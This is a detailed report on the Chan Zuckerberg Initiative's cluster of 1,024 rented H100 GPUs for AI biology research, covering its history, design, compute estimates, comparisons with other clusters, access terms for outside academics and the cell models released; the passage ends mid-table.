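# The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's H100 GPU Cluster for Nonprofit Life Sciences Research

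## Why CZI built a GPU cluster, and how the plan turned into a working system

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's GPU cluster is a system of 1,024 NVIDIA H100 chips for training artificial intelligence (AI) models of biology. Priscilla Chan, a physician, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, founded the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), a philanthropy, in 2015. CZI announced the cluster in September 2023. Its own researchers use it, and in 2025 CZI invited academics elsewhere in the United States to apply for a share of it.

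Zuckerberg and Chan have pledged 99 percent of their Facebook shares to CZI, according to AIwire (2025). They have given $4 billion to basic science since 2016, a total that excludes the cost of running the cluster, according to Fortune (2025). The scientific work happens largely at Biohub, a nonprofit research organization with institutes in San Francisco, Chicago and New York and an imaging institute in Redwood City, California. It was called the CZ Biohub Network in 2023. According to *An update from our founders*, the couple made Biohub their main philanthropy in November 2025 and turned CZI into its support organization, so the cluster that CZI called its own in early 2025 now serves Biohub.

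A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. To train an AI model, engineers feed it examples in batches and after each batch slightly adjust its weights, the numbers that determine what it predicts. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which suits GPUs well. Training a large model on one chip would take years, so engineers connect many chips into a cluster, with a fast network and shared storage, and run one job across all of them. The H100, on sale since 2022, was NVIDIA's leading data-center GPU when CZI made its plans.

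Single-cell methods measure gene activity in each cell separately, while older methods measured it as a blend of all the cells in a piece of tissue. AIwire credits single-cell sequencing with revealing thousands of cell types in the body, where biologists had long believed there were a few hundred. A virtual cell is an AI model meant to predict how a cell behaves and how it responds to a change such as a drug or an altered gene. One common way to train such a model is to hide some of a cell's gene readings and have the model fill them in, repeating this across millions of cells. Researchers hope that a model that fills them in well has learned something about which genes work together.

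### The announcement of September 2023

CZI announced the plan on September 19, 2023, in a press release titled *Chan Zuckerberg Science To Build AI GPU Cluster To Model Cell Systems*. CZI planned a cluster of "1,000+ GPUs" and promised that it would be among the first to power openly available models of human cells. The release did not name the chip, but the science reporter Justine Calma identified it as the H100 in *Chan Zuckerberg Initiative is building an expensive new AI GPU cluster*.

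The largest data source CZI planned to use was CELLxGENE, its software tool for sharing single-cell data in a standard format, which then held more than 50 million cells. About three quarters of the data came from researchers outside CZI. In their annual letter, *Building for This Moment*, Chan and Zuckerberg (2023) put the CELLxGENE collection for AI developers at 33 million unique cells from more than 500 datasets. The counts probably differ because the same cell can appear in more than one dataset.

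The other named sources were smaller and held different kinds of data. Tabula Sapiens, from the San Francisco Biohub, records gene activity in nearly 500,000 cells from 24 tissues and organs, most of them from a single donor. OpenCell, from the same institute, maps the locations of more than 1,300 human proteins inside the cell and about 30,000 interactions among proteins. CZI also planned to add large image sets from its imaging institute. These collections cannot be matched cell by cell. A gene-activity profile does not show where in the cell a protein sits, and an image of a protein leaves out most of the gene activity. Training one model on all of them is therefore a research problem that more GPUs make easier to attempt but do not solve.

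CZI wrote that access to the models "will lead to groundbreaking new discoveries", which could help scientists cure, prevent or manage every disease by 2100. Calma called these "really bold claims". She also noted that Chan and Zuckerberg had conceded in their MIT Technology Review essay that the cluster would be smaller than the systems companies use to develop commercial products. Four months later, Fortune (2024) reported that Zuckerberg's company planned to have 350,000 H100s, about 340 times as many as CZI's cluster has.

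Calma's doubt was about the size of the promise, not a technical objection. The wording also makes the promise hard to check, since the discoveries "will" come but the cures only "could", and the deadline is 2100. In their annual letter, Chan and Zuckerberg acknowledged that people tend to find the goal either impossible or inevitable, and placed themselves in between. A fairer test of the cluster is the nearer-term promise that scientists would get open models of cells they could not otherwise have had.

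### The founders' argument

The case for building the cluster is that data about cells have outgrown biologists' earlier methods, large AI models can learn from such data, and universities cannot afford the hardware to train those models, so a philanthropy should supply it.

The claim about data is the easiest to accept. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, so a table of 33 million cells with a column for each gene has about 660 billion entries, most of them zero. In *Biohub for Non-Biologists*, a Latent Space podcast interview from November 2025, Chan listed age, ancestry, sex and environmental exposure among the things that alter a cell, and said biology has "far too many dimensions for us to hold in our brains".

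It was less certain in 2023 that large models could make use of all this. CZI pointed to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and to ESM, a family of protein models that began at Meta. Both deal with molecules. In *Why CZI is uniquely positioned to accelerate scientific progress through AI*, Chan compared the step from molecules to cells to going from the orbit of one planet to the interactions of a whole solar system. She later told Latent Space that AlphaFold's developers had three decades of public data to train on. They also had a well-defined target, because a given protein sequence usually folds into a shape that a laboratory can measure and compare with the prediction. A cell has no single correct state. Its behavior depends on its neighbors, its history and the moment of measurement, and the single-cell methods behind most of CELLxGENE destroy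 the cell they measure. The success with proteins was a good reason to try the same approach on cells, but it did not show that the approach would work. Two years after the announcement, Zuckerberg told Latent Space that the work was "definitely at the beginning of this journey".

CZI said that computing infrastructure at scale was "cost prohibitive for many organizations, especially academic research institutions". It repeated the point in *CZI's AI Computing System Honored as a 'World Changing Idea'*, a notice about an award from the magazine Fast Company. Neither text gives a price or a survey of what universities owned. GPUs of this kind were also in short supply in January 2024, according to Fortune, and The Next Platform, a trade publication on large computers, reported that the big cloud companies had received the largest allocations of H100s in 2023. A university that found the money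 that year would probably still have had to wait behind the cloud companies.

In the Latent Space interview, Zuckerberg argued that philanthropy can fund scientific tools that government grants are poorly suited to support. The US National Institutes of Health spends far more than any private donor, but it spreads the money over many fairly small grants to individual investigators, while a new tool can take 10 to 15 years and hundreds of millions of dollars. He was speaking mostly of microscopes, but a thousand-GPU cluster fits the description.

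A donor could address universities' lack of computing power by giving them money or cloud credits and letting each laboratory decide how to spend them, but Zuckerberg argues that a funder has to operate some tools itself. His view has some technical support, because a thousand GPUs on one network can train a model that the same GPUs scattered over fifty campuses cannot. The drawback is that CZI decides which models the cluster trains. CZI's 2023 press release stressed giving outsiders access to finished models, which helps biologists who want predictions. Chan's letter that year also called the cluster a resource for academic teams developing their own models, and CZI acted on that when it opened its call for proposals in January 2025.

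### From a purchase to a rented cluster

In a September 2023 release, CZI said it was helping Biohub buy the equipment, and that a Biohub team specializing in high-performance computing would design the system and set it up. In the same release, CZI wrote of investing in GPUs "either on premise or in the cloud", so it had not ruled out renting. In their annual letter for 2023, which looks ahead to 2024, Chan and Zuckerberg repeated the plan and described what would happen "once it's up and running".

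Two job advertisements circulating by May 2024 suggest that both routes were then under consideration. In *Remote AI ML HPC Principal Engineer*, Chan Zuckerberg Biohub announced the "acquisition of the largest GPU cluster dedicated to AI for biology" and sought someone to build computing on its own premises, with cloud services as a supplement. CZI, meanwhile, wanted a software engineer to extend its systems so that training could run in "hosted Cloud GPU Compute services", an early sign of the arrangement it ended up with.

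Meanwhile, CZI was hiring the people who would use the cluster. In March 2024, it named Theofanis Karaletsos head of AI for science and tasked him with developing virtual cells on the new system (*CZI Launches AI Advisory Group and Residency Program*). The next month, Chan (2024) wrote in *How AI Can Uncover the Laws of Biology* that work on the first models had begun but that the strategy was in its "early days".

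CZI appears never to have announced when the cluster started running, so the date has to be inferred from the wording of its posts. On September 10, 2024, in *Priscilla Chan, Stephen Quake Discuss Accelerating Science With AI*, CZI wrote that it "is building" the cluster. On October 8, Stephen Quake, then its head of science, wrote in a post for CZI (2024) that its technology team was training models, but he didn't mention which machines it used. On December 12, in *2024 in Review*, CZI wrote that it had "built" the system. The full cluster probably came into use in the last months of 2024, a little over a year after CZI announced the project, though parts of it may have run earlier.

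The call for proposals that opened on January 9, 2025, *Accelerating and Scaling Biological Sciences With AI*, finally gave details of the cluster, a cloud-based system at CoreWeave with 1,024 H100s that CZI's teams were already using to develop cell models. CoreWeave fills data centers with GPUs and, as SiliconANGLE's *Vast Data and CoreWeave team up to provide enhanced AI data services* (2025) describes, rents out their computing power. According to The Next Platform, it began as a small cryptocurrency miner in New Jersey and had some 250,000 GPUs by March 2025, so CZI's share was about 0.4 percent of the total. So when CZI writes that it "built" the cluster, the word refers to funding and setting up a system in another company's data centers.

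Owning and renting differ partly in timing. An owner pays for the chips at the start, waits for delivery, and needs a building with enough power and cooling, as well as staff to replace broken parts. In return, the owner controls the machine and can keep it as long as it is useful. A renter can start as soon as the provider has chips free, leaves repairs to the provider, and can move to newer chips when the contract ends. But the renter pays the provider's profit and has no hardware to keep or sell afterwards.

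Whether buying a GPU is cheaper than renting one depends on how much it is used, which is usually measured in GPU-hours (one GPU for one hour). If a GPU, with its share of the server and network, costs C dollars to buy and r dollars an hour to run, and renting one costs p dollars an hour, owning becomes cheaper after C ÷ (p − r) hours of use. For illustration, if C is $40,000 and p − r is $2, the break-even point is 20,000 hours. That is about two years and three months of continuous use, or four and a half years if the GPU is idle half the time. This comparison assumes that the renter pays only for hours used, but a customer who reserves a whole cluster normally pays for idle hours as well. CZI's cluster offers just under 9 million GPU-hours a year (1,024 × 8,760), so each extra dollar on the hourly rate would add about $9 million to the annual bill.

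CZI has not published the rate it pays, and it has not explained in its public accounts of the cluster why it planned to buy equipment but ended up renting a system. The most obvious explanation is the shortage of H100s in 2023, when the cloud companies had them. Biohub's 2026 advertisement for a *Staff HPC Engineer* describes a mixed system, with computers on its own premises alongside GPUs rented from CoreWeave, Amazon and Google. The computers on its premises may include some of the equipment that CZI meant to help buy in 2023.

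### The parts of the system

CZI describes the layout as a DGX SuperPOD, NVIDIA's standard design for joining its servers into one large machine. Each server in the design holds eight H100s, so 1,024 GPUs require 128 servers. Very fast links connect the eight chips inside a server, and a dedicated network connects the servers.

The network matters because GPUs have to exchange results throughout training. In the simplest arrangement, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on a different batch of examples. Each GPU calculates how the weights should change, and all of them must exchange and average their results before any can begin the next step. This happens many thousands of times in one run, so if the network is slow, the GPUs spend much of their time waiting and the cluster does far less work than its chips could. Models too big for one GPU's memory depend even more on the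 network, because engineers have to split a single copy across several GPUs.

Slow storage can delay the work in the same way. CZI's cluster reads its data from a VAST Data system that keeps files on flash drives, the kind of memory in a phone or laptop, instead of spinning disks. Flash can fetch scattered pieces of data quickly, which training requires because engineers shuffle the examples so that the model does not see them in a fixed order. The drives use a type of flash called QLC, which stores four bits in each memory cell, making them cheaper for a given capacity but slower to write to. Write speed still matters because the model's weights are saved at intervals during a long run so that it can resume after a breakdown. VAST's storage was probably part of what CoreWeave offered and not a separate choice by CZI, because a release in AIwire (2023), published one week after CZI announced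 its cluster, said that CoreWeave was adopting VAST's storage for its GPU cloud.

The remaining layer is Kubernetes, the open-source software CoreWeave uses to assign jobs to servers. It takes jobs packaged with everything they need, places them on free servers and restarts them if a server fails. "Managed" means that CoreWeave's staff keep Kubernetes itself working. Many cloud companies divide a server into simulated computers called virtual machines, which let several customers share the server but run somewhat slower. CZI's users get "bare metal access" instead, so their programs run directly on the server. The computing specialist Glenn Lockwood notes that, as far as he knows, CoreWeave does not offer virtual machines.

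Kubernetes comes from web services, and many academic scientists have never used it. Most university supercomputers use Slurm, a scheduler where researchers request a number of GPUs for a length of time and then wait in a queue. Biohub has since combined the two. Its 2026 advertisement for a *Staff AI Infrastructure Engineer* describes clusters that run Slurm on top of Kubernetes, so researchers can submit jobs much as they would on a university supercomputer.

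## What 1,024 H100s can do, and how that compares with other research computing

The simplest way to judge the cluster's size is to calculate how long it would take to train an existing biology model. Engineers measure a training run by the number of FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) it takes, and a chip by how many it can do per second. A run of F operations on N chips, each with a peak speed of P operations per second, lasts F ÷ (N × P × U) seconds, where U is utilization, the share of peak speed that the run actually achieves.

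### The cluster's speed

N is 1,024, and P is about 989 trillion operations a second, the H100's "dense" speed in BF16, a 16-bit number format that engineers commonly use for training. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion, but according to a footnote, that figure assumes sparsity, and the speed is half as high without it. Sparsity is a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and it works only if engineers have forced two of every four neighboring weights to zero. Developers rarely train models that way, so using the larger figure would make the cluster look twice as fast as it is. When it introduced the chip, NVIDIA (2022) gave preliminary values of 1,000 trillion without sparsity and 2,000 trillion with it.

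These speeds are for the SXM version of the H100, which NVIDIA uses in its DGX servers and therefore in the layout CZI describes. The PCIe version, a card for ordinary servers, is about a quarter slower.

CZI has not published a utilization figure, so this calculation assumes 40 percent. Forecasts from the Kempner Institute, a Harvard center for the study of natural and artificial intelligence, suggest that this is reasonable for a well-run job. In October 2023, the institute estimated that its 144 A100s (the H100's predecessor) could train the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's language model Llama 2 in about six weeks. With 384 H100s added, it expected to train the 70-billion-weight version in two and a half months (Kempner Institute, 2023). Meta trained both versions on 2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, so the two runs required about 8.4 × 10²² and 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The forecasts therefore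 imply utilization of roughly 50 percent for the small model and 30 percent for the large one.

Less experienced teams can do much worse. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, timed the training of several models on one to eight GPUs. With default settings, training took about six times as long as the chips' peak speeds implied, or about 17 percent utilization. The best combination they found of known speed-up methods made training 4.3 times faster on average. Running a thousand GPUs adds delays from the network and breakdowns, so 20 percent is a realistic low case.

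At 40 percent of its peak speed, the cluster does about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 3.5 × 10²² a day. At 20 percent it does half as many.

### How long published models would take

ESM3 is a protein model from 2024. Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute released in 2025, is a model of DNA from all forms of life. Their developers trained both on other machines. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* estimates the total computation used to train these and several other models. Dividing those totals by the cluster's daily output gives the times below.

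| Model | Subject | Training FLOP | Days on the whole cluster at 40% | Days at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 1 | DNA, mostly of microbes | 1.26 × 10²² | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| xTrimo Large | Proteins | 6.0 × 10²³ | 17 | 34 |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 31 | 61 |
| Evo 2, largest version | DNA | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | 64 | 129 |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | Text | 3.64 × 10²⁵ | 1,040 | 2,080 |

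The cluster could therefore have trained each of the largest biology models of 2024 and early 2025 in one to four months, and Meta's largest language model of 2024 in almost three years. These times assume that nobody else is using the cluster. On 96 GPUs, the smallest share for which CZI accepts applications, training ESM3 would take almost 11 months at 40 percent of the GPUs' peak speed.

A common rule for checking the training totals multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens and then by six, because each token takes two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the weights should change. Evo 2 has 40.3 billion weights and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single DNA letter, so the rule gives 2.25 × 10²⁴, which matches the table. For ESM3, with 98 billion weights and 771 billion tokens, the rule gives 4.5 × 10²³,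 less than half the figure in the table. The table's figure is probably right, because Biohub's *ESM3* reports a total of more than 10²⁴, which the model's developers believed was the most computing ever applied to a biological model. The 771 billion probably counts distinct tokens, which the model went through more than twice. With the rule's total, ESM3's estimated training time would be 13 days instead of 31.

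Brixi and colleagues also note that their estimates ignore mixed precision and context length. Mixed precision means doing part of the work in a smaller number format, which can shorten a run because the H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with BF16. Context length is how much of a sequence the model reads at once, and longer contexts usually add work.

Training Evo 2 took longer than the formula suggests. NVIDIA reports that the largest version used 2,048 H100s, twice as many as CZI has. At 40 percent utilization, the formula gives a training time of 32 days on those chips, but Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* says training lasted "several months". If that means three months, the final model accounts for about 14 percent of the computing the chips could have done in that time. The period may also have included tests, restarts and the training of a smaller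 version, which the formula leaves out. A three-month project on those chips would have taken about six months on CZI's cluster.

Training speed also depends on the model's design. Brixi and colleagues compared designs at the scale of 40 billion weights and 1,024 GPUs. Evo 2's design trained up to 1.3 times as fast as a highly optimized transformer, the standard design for language models, on sequences of 16,000 letters, and up to three times as fast on sequences of a million letters. For very long stretches of DNA, a better design can therefore speed up training as much as tripling the number of GPUs would.

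### The reporting threshold of 2023

About six weeks after CZI announced the cluster, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report their most powerful AI models to the federal government. The order set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations for models in general and a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained primarily on "biological sequence data" (Federal Register, 2023). Companies with models above either threshold had to report safety tests, including any on whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop.

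At 40 percent utilization, CZI's cluster would reach the biological threshold of 10²³ operations in just under three days and 10²⁶ operations in almost eight years. At 20 percent, it would reach 10²³ in just under six days. Training ESM3 took about 11 times as many operations as the biological threshold, and training Evo 2 took about 22 times as many.

It is less clear that the order would have covered a virtual cell. Sequence data ordinarily means the order of the letters in DNA, RNA or proteins, but most of CELLxGENE records how active each gene is. A model trained mainly on those readings might have faced only the higher threshold. The rule for models also applied to "companies", so it may not have covered a philanthropy or a university.

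The order set a separate threshold for clusters, a peak of 10²⁰ operations a second in one data center. CZI's cluster peaks at about 1 percent of that in dense BF16, and 4 percent even with 8-bit numbers and sparsity. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), 11 days after CZI opened its cluster to outside applicants.

### What other researchers have

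In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions about the computing available to them for a single project. Respondents usually reported having one to eight GPUs for days or, at the higher end, weeks. Only 10 percent had access to H100s, 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing, and 41 percent said their institution's cluster could not run a job across several servers. The sample was small, and Khandelwal's team recruited it through social media and word of mouth. AI researchers also probably have better access to GPUs than most biologists.

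Eight H100s at 40 percent utilization would take almost 11 years to train ESM3. They also have too little memory. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 1.6 terabytes for a model of ESM3's size, and eight H100s have 0.64 terabytes in total. The survey therefore supports CZI's argument that ordinary academic laboratories could not train such models in 2024.

The richest universities had far more. Princeton University's *AI at Princeton* (2024) describes 300 H100s for research in fields "ranging from neuroscience to Near Eastern studies". Harvard's Kempner cluster had 528 GPUs after a purchase in October 2023, and its owner expected it to be among the world's largest academic machine-learning clusters.

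The Kempner cluster has since more than doubled. John (2026), in *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard*, reports a new total of 1,144 GPUs and 1.79 exaFLOPS, where one exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second. That is more GPUs than CZI has, but some are older and smaller chips. The Kempner Institute's *Kempner AI Cluster* lists them by type. The 424 H200s (which calculate as fast as H100s but have more memory), 384 H100s and 144 A100s come to 0.84 exaFLOPS in dense BF16 and 1.69 with sparsity, so the published total must include sparsity. CZI's cluster is still slightly faster, at 2.03 exaFLOPS with sparsity.

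John reports that Harvard can now reserve nearly 400 H200s for one large project without stopping everyone else's work. At 40 percent utilization, 400 of them could train ESM3 in about 11 weeks. In 2025, CZI requested proposals for models "that cannot be created with conventional university resources", but by 2026 at least one university could have created a model of ESM3's size. Most Harvard researchers will get less. In its request for proposals for the 2026 Accelerator Awards, Harvard's Kempner Institute offers faculty up to 64 GPUs for up to 30 days. If those GPUs were H100s, they could do about 6 percent of the computing used to train ESM3 in that time, or enough to train Evo 1 five times.

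Public machines have grown even faster. From summer 2024, the main AI system at the University of Texas at Austin's Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) was Vista, with 600 Grace Hopper nodes, according to *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility* (2026) by the center's director, Dan Stanzione. Each node combines a general-purpose processor with a GPU of the H100's generation. UT Austin's *UT Eclipses 5000 GPUs to Increase Dominance in Open Source AI* (2025) describes Vista's successor, Horizon, as the largest academic supercomputer in the United States. Horizon's 4,000 Blackwell GPUs were running by July 2026, according to TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026). Blackwell is the generation after the H100 and is more than twice as fast in BF16, so Horizon is at least eight times as fast as CZI's cluster. Britain's Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448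 Grace Hopper chips. Khandelwal and colleagues also mention a plan to give Swiss universities access to 10,000 H100s.

Drug companies' clusters are closer to CZI's in size. Recursion, a US company that uses AI to look for drugs, completed one with 504 H100s in 2024. In October 2025, Eli Lilly announced a system of 1,016 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, almost as many as CZI has but much faster. Both serve their owners' research. Meta's computing is on a much larger scale. News of its plan for 350,000 H100s came in January 2024, and a year later Zuckerberg said the company would end 2025 with more than 1.3 million GPUs.

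| Date | System | GPUs | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Kempner Institute, Harvard | 384 H100s and 144 A100s | General research at one university |
| March 2024 | Princeton University | 300 H100s | General research at one university |
| April 2024 | Typical academic project, in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues | 1–8, mostly older than the H100 | AI research |
| April 2024 (planned) | Swiss AI initiative | 10,000 H100s | General research at Swiss universities |
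| 2024 | Recursion | 504 H100s | The company's drug research |
| Summer 2024 | Vista, Texas | 600 Grace Hopper chips | General academic research |
| October 2024 | Gefion, Denmark | 1,528 H100s | General research, including by companies |
| End of 2024 (planned) | Meta | 350,000 H100s | The company's products and research |
| January 2025 | CZI | 1,024 H100s | Nonprofit biology |
| February 2025 | Evo 2 training run, Arc Institute | 2,048 rented H100s | One nonprofit biology project |
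| July 2025 | Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 Grace Hopper chips | General public research |
| October 2025 (announced) | Eli Lilly | 1,016 Blackwell Ultras | The company's drug research |
| Spring 2026 | Kempner Institute, Harvard | 1,144 of four types | General research at one university |
| July 2026 | Horizon, Texas | 4,000 Blackwells | General academic research |

### Was it "one of the largest"?

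The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (2023) announced that its computing system would be among the world's largest "dedicated to nonprofit life science research". Some press coverage made a broader claim. Science Times (2023), for example, left out the limit to life science and said the system would be one of the biggest AI clusters usable for nonprofit research.

In 2023, CZI's version was a fair description of the plan. The planned 1,000 H100s were more than two and a half times the number Harvard bought that autumn. The looser version was harder to defend even then, because some general-purpose public machines were already far larger. The US Department of Energy's Frontier, for example, had more than 37,000 GPUs. CZI was also comparing a planned machine with existing ones. By the end of 2024, Denmark's Gefion had opened with one and a half times as many H100s as CZI's cluster.

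As of 2026, the claim depends entirely on the words "dedicated to nonprofit life science research". None of the larger permanent systems in the table is reserved for nonprofit biology, so CZI's cluster may still be among the largest of its kind, but there is no public register of such clusters to confirm this. It is now medium-sized among all the machines academic biologists can apply to use.

The restriction to biology does have practical value. Biologists have to compete for time on TACC's systems, which more than 125,000 researchers and students from many fields have used since 2001. If biology received a tenth of Horizon's GPU time, its share would be equivalent to roughly 900 H100s, a little less than CZI's whole cluster.

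### Was CZI the "only" philanthropy?

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative made the second claim in its January 2025 call for proposals, where it called itself "the only philanthropic organization to fund and build" one of the largest systems of this kind.

Gefion is the strongest challenge to this claim. Most of its funding came from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish philanthropy that controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk, and the rest came from Denmark's state export and investment fund. It had been running for more than two months when CZI's call appeared. Gefion does not contradict the claim's literal wording, because it is a general-purpose machine that also serves companies and so is not "dedicated to nonprofit life sciences research". But readers would be wrong to infer that no other philanthropy had paid for a research computer of this size.

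The word "build" is also a problem for CZI, which rents its cluster from CoreWeave. If building means owning the hardware, Gefion fits better, because the company that the foundation and the state fund set up to run it owns the machine. If renting counts, the Arc Institute's 2,048 H100s are relevant too. Arc, a nonprofit that relies heavily on philanthropy, used twice CZI's number of GPUs for a biology model. But Arc had them for one project, while CZI set up a lasting system that it could share with other laboratories.

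The Kempner cluster has the same donors as CZI's. Martinez and Mezitis (2023) reported in the Harvard Crimson that the institute was founded with a $500 million donation from Zuckerberg and Chan. The cluster serves robotics and language research as well as biomedicine, so it does not contradict CZI's wording either. By 2026, the couple's giving supported two research clusters of more than 1,000 GPUs each, only one of which was reserved for biology.

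## Who can use the cluster, and what has been trained on it

CZI published detailed rules for outside academics who applied for time on the cluster in 2025, but it has not said how its own teams share the cluster or how much of its capacity they keep.

### Inside users

The AI team under Theofanis Karaletsos was the cluster's intended first user. The residency program that CZI announced along with his appointment brought in other users. One resident, Emma Lundberg, and her team made SubCell, a model of cell images. The staff of EvolutionaryScale, which builds protein models, probably became users when they joined Biohub in November 2025.

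In Biohub's *AI has entered the biology chat*, Sara Simmonds and James Pearce explain how staff divided the work on one model, TranscriptFormer. AI researchers built and trained it, computational biologists such as Simmonds collected the data and tested what the model could do, and a central engineering group helped run the infrastructure. An outside laboratory had to find its own people for all of these jobs.

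### Applying for time in 2025

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) accepted applications only from US nonprofit institutions, including universities, hospitals and government agencies. Every collaborating institution also had to be in the United States. The project's leader and up to three co-leaders needed faculty positions or equivalent independent posts, with or without tenure, so doctoral students and most postdoctoral researchers could not apply in their own names. CZI also excluded its own employees and those of Meta, presumably to avoid conflicts of interest.

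CZI collected applications on the third Wednesday of each month, starting just six days after it opened the call in January 2025. Probably few teams met the initial deadline, because a university official first had to sign a four-page form accepting terms that CZI called "non-negotiable".

CZI limited written proposals to 1,500 words, plus an optional page of figures or early results. Applicants also had to state how many GPUs, servers and processor cores they needed for each phase of the project, for how long, and how the model or its data would grow. They had to estimate their storage needs and explain what they would do if they ran out of computing time. CZI strongly preferred projects that used PyTorch, an open-source library for building AI models.

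Independent experts reviewed the proposals for scientific merit, and CZI's staff made the final decisions in consultation with scientific advisers. Projects on virtual cells had priority, although CZI would consider any project related to its goal of curing, preventing or managing all diseases. It also weighed each team's expertise and what the team could contribute to a network of collaborators. CZI did not commit to a set number of awards and gave unsuccessful applicants no feedback.

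### The terms of an award

Winners received GPU time for up to a year but no money. Universities also agreed in the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Institutional Approval Form* not to charge overhead. A laboratory that needed an engineer to keep a large training run going had to pay that person from another grant.

In return, teams had to share their code and their models' weights. New code needed a permissive license, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, or another license that CZI approved. Permissive licenses let anyone reuse the code, including companies. Teams also had to post their papers as preprints by the time they first submitted them to a journal. They could train only on public or de-identified data, such as the CELLxGENE collection.

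CZI reviewed code before release, checking it against the law and its own guidelines for responsible AI. It also wanted teams to develop their code publicly throughout the project, on a code-sharing site it would host. The two are hard to reconcile unless CZI reviews only finished versions.

Universities could still patent inventions, but they had to let academics and others, including companies, use them freely for noncommercial work. They also had to prefer licenses that more than one company could hold. CZI received a permanent, free license for noncommercial use, which it could pass on to others. These terms fit CZI's aim of open science but would have put off a scientist who hoped to found a company with exclusive rights to a model.

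### The 96-GPU minimum

The smallest request CZI would consider was 96 GPUs, or 12 of the cluster's 128 servers. The cluster could therefore hold at most ten projects at once, even if CZI's own staff stopped using it. If CZI kept half the machine, it could hold five. The total number of awards could be higher, because some projects might last only a few months.

A team with 96 GPUs for a full year would have about 840,000 GPU-hours (96 × 8,760). Such an award is worth about $840,000 for every dollar an H100 costs to rent per hour. Most teams would probably have used fewer hours, since CZI applied the minimum to a project's main training phase and expected smaller experiments first.

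The minimum makes sense because the cluster was built to do what universities cannot. If CZI had allocated eight GPUs at a time, it could have served 128 laboratories, but each would have received about as much as the better-equipped academics in the 2024 survey by Khandelwal and colleagues already had. The fast network between the servers would have gone unused. Supporting ten large projects also takes fewer staff than supporting 128 small ones.

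But the minimum shut out small laboratories and those without engineers. Many academics in the same survey could not run a job across several servers at their own institutions, so they could not have practiced before asking for twelve servers. Harvard's Kempner Institute, whose largest awards are smaller than CZI's minimum, says it encourages smaller projects equally.

Many useful models of cells also need far less computing. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) trained its model, scOntoFM, on six H200s in about 30 hours, or 180 GPU-hours. An award of 96 GPUs for a year would provide enough GPU-hours to repeat that run more than 4,600 times.

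CZI could have served some smaller laboratories with little sacrifice. Ten projects of the minimum size leave 64 GPUs unused, enough to give eight laboratories one server each.

### Who received time

CZI closed the call on May 12, 2025, more than five weeks before the June 18 deadline. Strong demand is the most likely reason, because CZI had said it would stop taking applications once it had allocated the whole cluster. But it had also reserved the right to close the call at any time, and it has not explained the decision.

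Neither CZI nor Biohub appears to have published a list of the winners, although the rules allowed CZI to make successful proposals public. There also seems to have been no second call. In October 2026, Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* described $100 million for research outside Biohub, but that money is part of a program for producing biological data.

Without a list of winners, outsiders cannot tell how many laboratories received access, whether they were mostly at rich universities, or what they produced. The winners' papers should eventually provide some of this information, because CZI requires them to acknowledge the award. A one-year project that began in mid-2025 would have ended by mid-2026. Its final technical report would have been due within a month, but that goes to CZI.

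### The cell models

The models CZI and Biohub have released are better documented than the awards. The table lists the main models, ending with the protein models from 2026.

| Release | Model | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| By December 2024 | SubCell | Predicts from cell images how drugs affect proteins |
| By December 2024 | scGenePT | Predicts how cells respond to drugs or altered genes |
| April 2025 | TranscriptFormer | Identifies cell types and diseased cells in many species |
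| July 2025 | GREmLN | Models the networks through which genes control one another |
| By November 2025 | rBio | Answers questions about biology in conversation |
| November 2025 | VariantFormer | Predicts gene activity in different tissues from a person's genetic variants |
| November 2025 | CryoLens | Compares structures in three-dimensional electron-microscope images of cells |
| November 2025 | scLDM | Generates realistic artificial single-cell data |
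| May 2026 | ESMC and ESMFold2 | Represent proteins, predict their structures and help design new ones |

The dates for TranscriptFormer and GREmLN come from Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Advancing Scientific Discovery With AI*.

CZI has linked its cell models to the cluster only in general terms. In the call for proposals, it wrote that the cluster was being used to "develop and improve cell models" on its virtual cells platform, a website where it shares models and data, but it did not name the models. When Biohub (2025) announced VariantFormer, CryoLens and scLDM and described GREmLN and rBio, it mentioned its computing capacity but did not say which machines the models were trained on.

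TranscriptFormer is the model most likely to have been trained on the cluster, because CZI's own staff built it and it appeared on the platform less than four months after the call opened. SubCell and scGenePT are less certain, because their developers had finished them by December 2024, when the full cluster had probably only just come into use.

Those two early models represent different approaches to the virtual cell. According to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Lundberg's team trained SubCell on 1.1 million images from the Human Protein Atlas, a public collection that maps human proteins. Karaletsos's scGenePT combines laboratory measurements with text from the scientific literature. CZI reported that it predicted cells' responses more accurately than models trained on only one kind of data.

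TranscriptFormer treats a cell somewhat like a sentence, with its genes as the words. It is trained to predict, one gene at a time, which genes are active in a cell and how strongly. Pearce, Simmonds and colleagues describe three versions of the model in *TranscriptFormer*.

| Version | Training cells | Species | Trainable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-Sapiens | 57 million | Human only | 368 million |
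| TF-Exemplar | 110 million | Human, mouse, zebrafish, fruit fly and a roundworm | 542 million |
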